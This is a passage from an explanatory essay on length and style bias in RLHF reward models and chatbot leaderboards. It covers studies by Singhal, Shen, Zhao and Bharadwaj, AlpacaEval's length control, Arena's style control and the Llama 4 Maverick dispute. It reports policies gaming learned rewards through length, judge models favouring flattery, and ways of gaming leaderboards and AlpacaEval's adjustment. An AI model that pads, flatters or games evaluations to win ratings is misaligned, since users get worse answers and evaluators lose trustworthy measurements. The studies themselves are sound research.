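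The printed WebGPT examples give mixed evidence on whether the longer answers after PPO were better. One question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterward, it wrote seven sentences and concluded that staying in bed was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort", which doesn't explain why people stay in bed while asleep. Another question asks which mixture a strong magnet can separate. The model first chose paper and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminum nails, then explained at length why each of the other options was wrong.

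### A reward for length alone

If the learned reward mostly measured length, a policy trained on length alone should do about as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The score peaks at 1 when an answer matches the target length $L$ and falls steadily as the answer gets shorter or longer. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, the researchers also took eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest.

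| Average length in tokens, and win rate against the supervised model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Policy trained on length alone | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Policy trained on length alone, with no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

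The policies in the first two rows did about equally well. With 500 questions per comparison, chance alone can easily shift a win rate by two points, so differences of one or two points mean little.

Singhal and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's simulated judges, a panel of OpenAI models that choose between answers, and warned that these judges might have their own length bias. Such a bias could inflate the win rates in every row.

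Length alone can't explain all the results in the table. On WebGPT, the longest of eight supervised answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length must have changed the answers in some other way that the judges liked. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged the policy from filling space with repetition, so it produced more descriptive text instead. Results on WebGPT and RLCD were weaker without the penalty, which fits this explanation.

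The experiment is therefore better evidence against the learned rewards than for length as a measure of quality. According to these judges, a reward learned from thousands of comparisons was hardly more useful than a formula based only on length.

### Weak preferences, strong correlations

The preferences themselves leaned only moderately toward length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
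| How often the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| How often the reward model scored the preferred answer higher | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The 55.7% for WebGPT is close to the 54% to 57% for OpenAI's labelers on Reddit summaries. But the scores from the reward model trained on the WebGPT choices closely followed length. This correlation was measured among eight answers to the same question, so it isn't explained by some questions needing longer answers than others.

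To find out why, they tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair, measured as the gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers, over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which suggests that the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model usually favored the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs whose preferred answer was shorter. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a fairly small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer was preferred, may have had an outsized influence on training.

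The reward model trained on WebGPT may have had little besides length to learn from. The labelers' most important criterion was whether the references supported the answer, but the examples that Singhal and colleagues print show only questions and answers. If the reward model did not see the references either, it could not check this. That would also explain why the model predicted only 61.5% of the labels, when two of OpenAI's labelers agreed 73% of the time.

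A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate. Average lengths also rose under DPO, which does not use a separate reward model. They went from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

The RLCD results show that a reward model can learn to strongly favor longer answers without any humans choosing between answers. Presumably the language model wrote more when its prompt asked for a helpful reply. OpenAI's explanation that trainers preferred longer answers may be correct for ChatGPT, but verbosity in another assistant would not be enough to show that its labelers had the same preference.

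Not every kind of preference favors length. The researchers trained another reward model on comparisons in which people had chosen the more harmless reply. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and a policy trained on it did not write longer answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so brevity was a useful clue to harmlessness. The policy's answers eventually started to look strange, so it may have found other shortcuts.

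### Remedies that worked on one dataset and failed on another

Singhal and colleagues tried seven ways to stop the growth. Four changed the PPO stage:

- They raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12.
- They rescaled rewards using the average and spread of recent batches.
- They subtracted a penalty for length from the reward.
- They replaced overlong answers with others from the same batch, so that the policy never learned from them.

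The other three changed the reward model's training data:

- They balanced the data by discarding pairs until the preferred answer was shorter by a given amount as often as it was longer by that amount.
- They added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question beat a good answer to a different question.
- They kept only about half of the pairs, chosen for the reward model's low confidence in them.

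The table compares each result with the standard policy, so 50% means that the judges liked the two equally.

| Average length in tokens, and win rate against the standard policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard policy | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Supervised model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
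| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |
| No learning from long answers | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Balanced data | No result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Added mismatched pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. Penalizing or excluding long answers often caused this, which is further evidence that the policies depended on length to raise their reward.

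On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards removed most of the added length with almost no loss in judged quality. The policy wrote 128 tokens instead of 230, and the judges still chose its answers 49% of the time. If the judges favored longer answers, the extra 100 tokens improved the answers even less than this result suggests.

Balancing the data gave the best result on Stack. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's, and judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. The reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, while its accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above guessing. The votes evidently contained information about quality that a reward model could learn once length was no longer a useful clue.

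The same method failed on WebGPT, where accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, even though longer replies had stopped winning more often than shorter ones. Perhaps other features of the helpful replies also correlated with length, so the reward model still favored longer text indirectly.

Adding mismatched pairs was the only change to the data that did not reduce the reward model's accuracy on any dataset. These pairs trained the model to prefer answers that fit the question. Although they had nothing to do with length, adding them lowered the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43.

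### A second model to absorb the length bias

Other researchers tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model instead of changing the data. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two models together. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other was much smaller and was trained with a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input text, so that it would pick up crude features such as length but miss most of the meaning.

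The researchers multiply the two models' outputs and train both models so that the product predicts labelers' choices. When the small model can already predict a choice from length, the main model has less to learn from that choice. The researchers then discard the small model and train the policy on the main model's scores. Park and colleagues' length penalty, described in the previous section, is similar, but it fixes the effect of length in advance.

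Shen and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which people had chosen the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. They trained policies starting from three supervised models. For the model whose replies grew most, ordinary training increased the average length from 513 to 689, while the two-model method increased it only to 586, preventing a little over half of the growth. These lengths are probably in characters, since replies were capped at 512 tokens.

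Human judges preferred the new policy to the ordinary one 57% of the time, counting ties as half a win, but preferred it to the supervised model only 54% of the time. This suggests that people may have liked the ordinary policy less than the supervised model it started from. The researchers used few samples for the human evaluation and do not say how many, so the difference may be due to chance.

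The small model probably also learned things other than length, some of which may have been worth keeping in the main model. It was meant to capture the length bias, but in one test it predicted 66.6% of people's choices, nearly as many as the main model's 67.5%. Always picking the longer reply would have been right only 58% of the time on a test set drawn from the same Anthropic data. Shen and colleagues say that the method reduces length bias without necessarily eliminating it.

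Their appendix returns to the Reddit summaries. A policy trained with the usual KL penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) wrote summaries averaging 51 tokens, while one trained without the penalty averaged 220. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time. So the KL penalty prevented extreme growth in length here, though it can't stop a policy from favoring somewhat longer text.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

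Most later corrections assumed that each extra token adds the same amount to the reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead let a small network learn the relationship. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who worked on Reddit summaries.)

Their method has three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model, length bias included. They then train a small network that sees only the length of a reply and tries to predict its reward, so whatever it predicts correctly must be related to length. In the last stage, they continue training the reward model with two goals, which are to predict people's choices and to keep its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions:

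$$\text{loss}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]+\left|\rho(r,\hat r)\right|$$

The first term is the usual pairwise loss, where $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the second term, $\hat r$ is the reward predicted from length alone, and $\rho$ is its correlation with the reward model's actual reward. The small network and the reward model take turns training for eight steps each, so the small network can find any remaining length bias and the reward model can then remove it.

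The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's data with two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model scored the preferred reply higher.

| | Preferred reply longer | Preferred reply shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 2, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
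| Gemma 2, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The ordinary Gemma reward model was right less than half the time on pairs where people had preferred the shorter reply. Its overall accuracy was still 66.4%, because people had preferred the longer reply in most pairs and the model did well on those. After the correction, accuracy was nearly the same on both kinds of pair, and overall accuracy fell little or not at all.

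Zhao, Cai and colleagues then used the reward models both to pick the best of eight replies and to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO training. GPT-4 compared the resulting replies with the supervised model's.

| Average length in tokens, and win rate against the supervised model | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, best of eight | 148, 73.8% | 125, 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 254, 61.7% | 174, 67.3% |
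| Gemma 2, best of eight | 179, 65.8% | 123, 67.8% |
| Gemma 2, DPO | 267, 59.8% | 189, 61.6% |

The replies became shorter and won more often in all four cases. Length-controlled win rates also rose, by 2 to 4 points. The corrected models beat two methods that assume length has a constant effect. But the evaluation relied on GPT-4, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the shorter replies.

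In the small network's fitted curve, reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off and sometimes fell slightly. A reasonable reader might respond in much the same way, since a very short reply often leaves out something useful that a long one would usually include. OpenAI's news ratings had shown a similar pattern, with extra length worth more in the policies' short summaries than in the longer human-written references.

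This makes it harder to know how much of the correlation between reward and length to remove. Zhao, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that people often favor detailed replies for good reasons and sometimes ask for long ones, so the right correlation may not be zero, but their method still pushes it toward zero. They attribute the drop in accuracy on pairs with a longer preferred reply to the loss of a shortcut, but people may have wanted more detail in some of those pairs.

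### Lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Researchers have studied length most, perhaps because it is easy to measure, but a reward model can learn other features of style in the same way. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. They used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to have GPT-4o make pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature.

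For each feature, people compared 100 such pairs, with three judgments per pair. Four open reward models and three commercial language models of the time also chose between the versions. On average, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

The preference for lists has the clearest connection to people's own choices. Models favored the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people favored it about as often as the reward models did. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one of the two replies used a list, that reply was preferred 65.5% of the time. People may find lists easier to read, but choosing them in individual comparisons doesn't show that they want lists in every reply.

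In the same sample, when only one reply used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. But people liked jargon less when the two versions differed mainly in their use of it, and the reward models disagreed with them on more than half of those pairs. Perhaps the replies with jargon in the training data were also better informed, so labelers chose them for their content and the reward models learned to reward the vocabulary.

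The reward models also disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness. Most of the questions were about language-processing research, where a reply that makes many broad claims is clearly worse than one that makes a few specific ones. The researchers suggest that labelers may penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. That would be a shortcut in the labeling, but the study did not test whether labelers take it.

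The evidence that human choices reward flattery is weak. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models favored it no more than people did. The commercial models, acting as judges, chose it 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who used such a model to choose between replies could therefore introduce flattery that human labelers would not have rewarded. But the test may understate how much people like agreement. The example in the paper opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and people who reject that may still prefer a reply that shares their opinion without such open praise.

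Models favored the longer version 60.1% of the time, but not all of the added text was padding. In the paper's example, the short reply mentions that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling and a recommended 30 minutes a day, which a reader could reasonably want to know.

The connection to the training data is also only a correlation, because Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a reward model on data without these imbalances to see whether the preferences disappeared. The paper treats the choices in its sample as human, but the pairs came from a collection that combines several datasets, so some of the labels may not have come directly from people.

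As a remedy, the researchers took training pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected reply, and trained the reward models further on the altered pairs. This trained the models not to favor a worse reply because it had gained a list or some jargon. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 points.

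Disagreement rose for the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already favored lists about as often as people did, and had favored flattery somewhat less often than people did, so training them against these features moved them further from people's choices.

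## Style and length on chatbot leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank chatbots by votes on single answers, which gives developers another reason to train for lists, length and cheerfulness. The best known, Chatbot Arena, started in 2023 within the research group LMSYS and later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs" and gives no other criteria.

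*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, describes how its operators turn these votes into a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score $s$ and predicts each vote from the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that on this scale, a chatbot with a 400-point lead has odds of about 10 to 1 of beating its opponent. Apart from the units, the formula behind the scale is the pairwise one OpenAI used to train its 2020 reward model, with a score for each chatbot instead of each summary. It has the same limitation, since a vote records which answer won but not why.

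Small advantages matter at the top of a leaderboard. According to LLM Reference, a website that tracks model scores, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Arena's text ranking on October 22, 2026 with 1,517 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon led it six days later with 1,528. An 11-point gap corresponds to winning about 51.5% of votes. If making a model's answers longer and tidier raised its win rate against an equal rival from 50% to 54%, the model would gain 28 points with no improvement in its knowledge.

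### AlpacaEval's adjustment for length

AlpacaEval is a cheaper leaderboard in which a language model judges the answers. The tested model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that each answer is better than a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's developers did not at first correct for the judge's bias toward longer answers because people had shown a similar bias in the data they analyzed. But model developers could exploit the judge's bias much further than they could probably have exploited people's.

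Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$q(y=1)=\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\text{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $y=1$ means that the judge prefers the tested model $m$ to the baseline $b$. The $\theta$ terms measure the quality of the two models, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the effect of length. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other, with $\gamma_x$ as the difficulty of instruction $x$. Padding soon stops making a difference because the function tanh levels off. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's counts as 0.76, and an answer three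 standard deviations longer counts as 0.995.

They then set the length term to zero, as OpenAI had done in 2020, and averaged over the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

The main difference from the 2020 regression is that each tested model has its own length coefficient. This avoids the doubtful assumption that extra length helps every system equally. But when a model always writes more than the baseline, the regression can't use data from other models to estimate the effect of length, as the 2020 regression could.

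Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible or to answer "with as much detail as possible", to see how easily developers could game the benchmark.

| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Told to be concise | No extra instruction | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
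| Mixtral 8x7B, ordinary | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1, ordinary | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt had moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 percentage points, and the adjustment cut that to 10. The adjustment worked even better for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1, the range only narrowed from 15 points to 12, so the instruction still raised its win rate. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, because a model told to give detail may also include more useful information.

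The adjustment changed the leaderboard's rankings. Before it, an open model from Snorkel won 34.9% of comparisons and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 won 15.8%, but Snorkel's answers were more than twice as long. After it, their win rates were 30.0% and 30.2%. Open models trained on preferences dropped the most places, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had, knowingly or not, optimized for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

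Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's main ranking did not yet adjust for length, so the closer match means only that GPT-4's judgments favored longer answers more than human voters did. The voters may also have favored them to some degree.

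Matching the Arena is also a limited goal. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between the preferences of language-model judges and more concrete measures of alignment.

A developer can game an adjustment for length by cutting a model's worst answers to a few characters and leaving its best ones alone. The regression will then attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the model would win far more often at full length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to answers from GPT-4, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small unless the data strongly support a large one, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. Averaging the win rates for longer and shorter answers was much more vulnerable to this manipulation.

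### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, the Arena's operators applied a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) opens by asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. LMSYS added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the answer's length in tokens and its counts of headers, lists and bold passages.

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\right),\qquad z_k=\text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{A,k}-f_{B,k}}{f_{A,k}+f_{B,k}}\right)$$

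Here $f_{A,k}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The new ranking uses only the $\beta$ terms, as if the two answers had the same style.

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure before normalization, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. For length, this is close to the 2020 method, because $(a-b)/(a+b)$ equals $\tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{a}{b}\right)$. Both methods depend only on the ratio of the two lengths, and they are nearly proportional when the lengths are similar. Like OpenAI, LMSYS used one length coefficient for all models.

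Despite the resemblance, there is no documented evidence that the later methods derive from the 2020 study, and neither LMSYS nor Dubois and colleagues cite it. LMSYS describes its approach as a standard statistical technique and cites Dubois and colleagues as a recent example, while Dubois and colleagues refer to textbooks on causal inference. Both cite Park and colleagues, who had worked with OpenAI's 2020 comparisons, so the 2020 study may have influenced them indirectly. But adding a suspected confounder to a regression is so common that the teams could easily have arrived at it independently.

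LMSYS estimated the coefficients three ways.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If "normalize" has its usual meaning of dividing by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on the Arena's scale. A lead of one standard deviation in the number of lists would be equivalent to about 5 points. Formatting appears to matter much more when the regression leaves out length, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists and headers.

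The 56% is close to the 54% to 57% of pairs in which OpenAI's labelers had chosen the longer of two Reddit summaries. This may be a coincidence, because the two comparisons involved very different texts and typical differences in length. Still, in both cases a fairly mild preference had large effects once someone optimized or ranked models by it.

| Overall rank | Before | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
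|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On a subset of harder prompts, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but it gained only one place on the harder prompts and stayed 6th overall after the full adjustment.

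LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. Answers that work through a reasoning problem step by step are longer and more likely to be right, so the regression may attribute some of the effect of correctness to length. OpenAI's 2020 length adjustment had the same weakness.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model showed what a developer could gain by tuning for Arena voters. When Meta released the Llama 4 models, it advertised Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The Arena version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one that people could download.

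LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Some readers were baffled that voters had liked them. Mowshowitz quotes one who called the winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad".

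In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its rules. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. The article adds that the Arena's rules did not explicitly ban customized models. It says Meta had labeled this one experimental but had not said that the score did not apply to the downloadable model.

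LMArena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AiNews reports that it ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Style may not explain the whole difference, because Meta may have changed other things when it customized the model. Arena later provided some evidence on this by adding the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to its regression. It used a Google model to classify tone from very negative to very positive. After this change, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

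The original style control had no term for emojis or cheerfulness, so a model could benefit from both and still rank well after the adjustment. Any such correction covers only the features it measures. The results also need careful interpretation. For example, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them and like it when it does.

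### Arena's rules and rankings in 2026

Arena now treats the style-controlled ranking as its standard text ranking, and LLM Reference lists it as the default view. Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the unadjusted ranking became the default for search in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there and Arena wanted to study how.

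Arena has also kept finding new biases to correct. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. It found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, so it added a term to the regression for each bias. A separate leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses votes as well as behavior such as file downloads and retries.

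The rules for developers are stricter than they were in early 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, allows only publicly available models on the leaderboard. A developer who wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. These rules would apparently have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard.

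They still leave room to tune for voters. Developers may test several unreleased variants privately, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) had criticized because it let them report scores selectively. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of that paper's factual claims. Luck alone can make the best variant look better than it is. If a developer tested ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, the highest score would be about 17 points too high on average. Arena therefore marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in, but new votes won't remove an advantage gained by picking the variant with the most popular style. Developers of public models may also choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and AlpacaEval had shown how much one such instruction can affect a model's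 score.

### Newer evidence that voters reward style

Scale AI, which had supplied labelers for both of OpenAI's summarization studies, started its own leaderboard in 2025. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes asking users to compare two answers during ordinary conversations, one of them from the model they are already talking to. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Those are very large differences in length, and the raw figures don't separate the effect of length from that of model quality.

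Without any adjustment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first. When Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time, it fell to fourth and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat moved into first. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text where other models used formatting, and controlling for formatting alone moved it from ninth to fifth.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with careful thought. If so, loading time is a clearer shortcut than length, because waiting adds nothing to an answer. But a model may have taken longer on a given question because it was working out a better answer, and Scale AI acknowledges that its regression may miss such factors.

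About 60% of these users made three or fewer comparisons, so most were not leaderboard enthusiasts. Most of their prompts were everyday questions and conversation rather than coding or difficult reasoning. Both facts make the results more relevant to ordinary use, although 89% of the users had at least some college education.

### The case for counting style as quality

All these adjustments are meant to remove the effect of style on votes, which is harder to justify in open voting than it was in OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI's labelers had instructions that defined a good summary, so a researcher could say that a labeler had chosen wrongly. Arena visitors ask their own questions and decide for themselves what a good answer is. A visitor who picks the version of a recipe with numbered steps, or a fuller explanation because it saves a follow-up question, has not made a mistake. LMSYS itself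 wrote that an effect of style "makes sense", and LMArena has described tone, formatting and emotional resonance as components of human preference.

On this view, the unadjusted ranking is the real result and the adjusted one is hypothetical. Someone who will use a chatbot without customizing it should care about its usual style. Style control could lead that person to choose a model whose answers are accurate but tiresome to read.

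The argument is weaker where voters can't judge the content. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Hardly anyone who asks a factual question wants a wrong answer, so a voter who picks one because it is long and fluent has made a mistake by their own standards.

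Style is also much easier to change than knowledge. Users can ask a chatbot for lists or shorter answers, but no instruction will supply knowledge that a model lacks. Someone choosing between models therefore has good reason to look at the adjusted ranking first. A developer's gain from style may also matter little to users, because they could have got the same style from a rival by asking.

An average preference may not describe any one voter. The vote data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* don't identify voters, and one person may have voted many times. The length coefficient of 0.249 could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers longer answers, or that many people strongly prefer them while others prefer short ones. In the second case, a chatbot that always writes long answers would win the vote but annoy a large minority.

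Regressions on existing votes can't show how much of voters' preference for style is a preference for better content. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, in which voters could see the same content in different styles. Arena's changelog for July 2025 to October 2026 doesn't mention any such trial.
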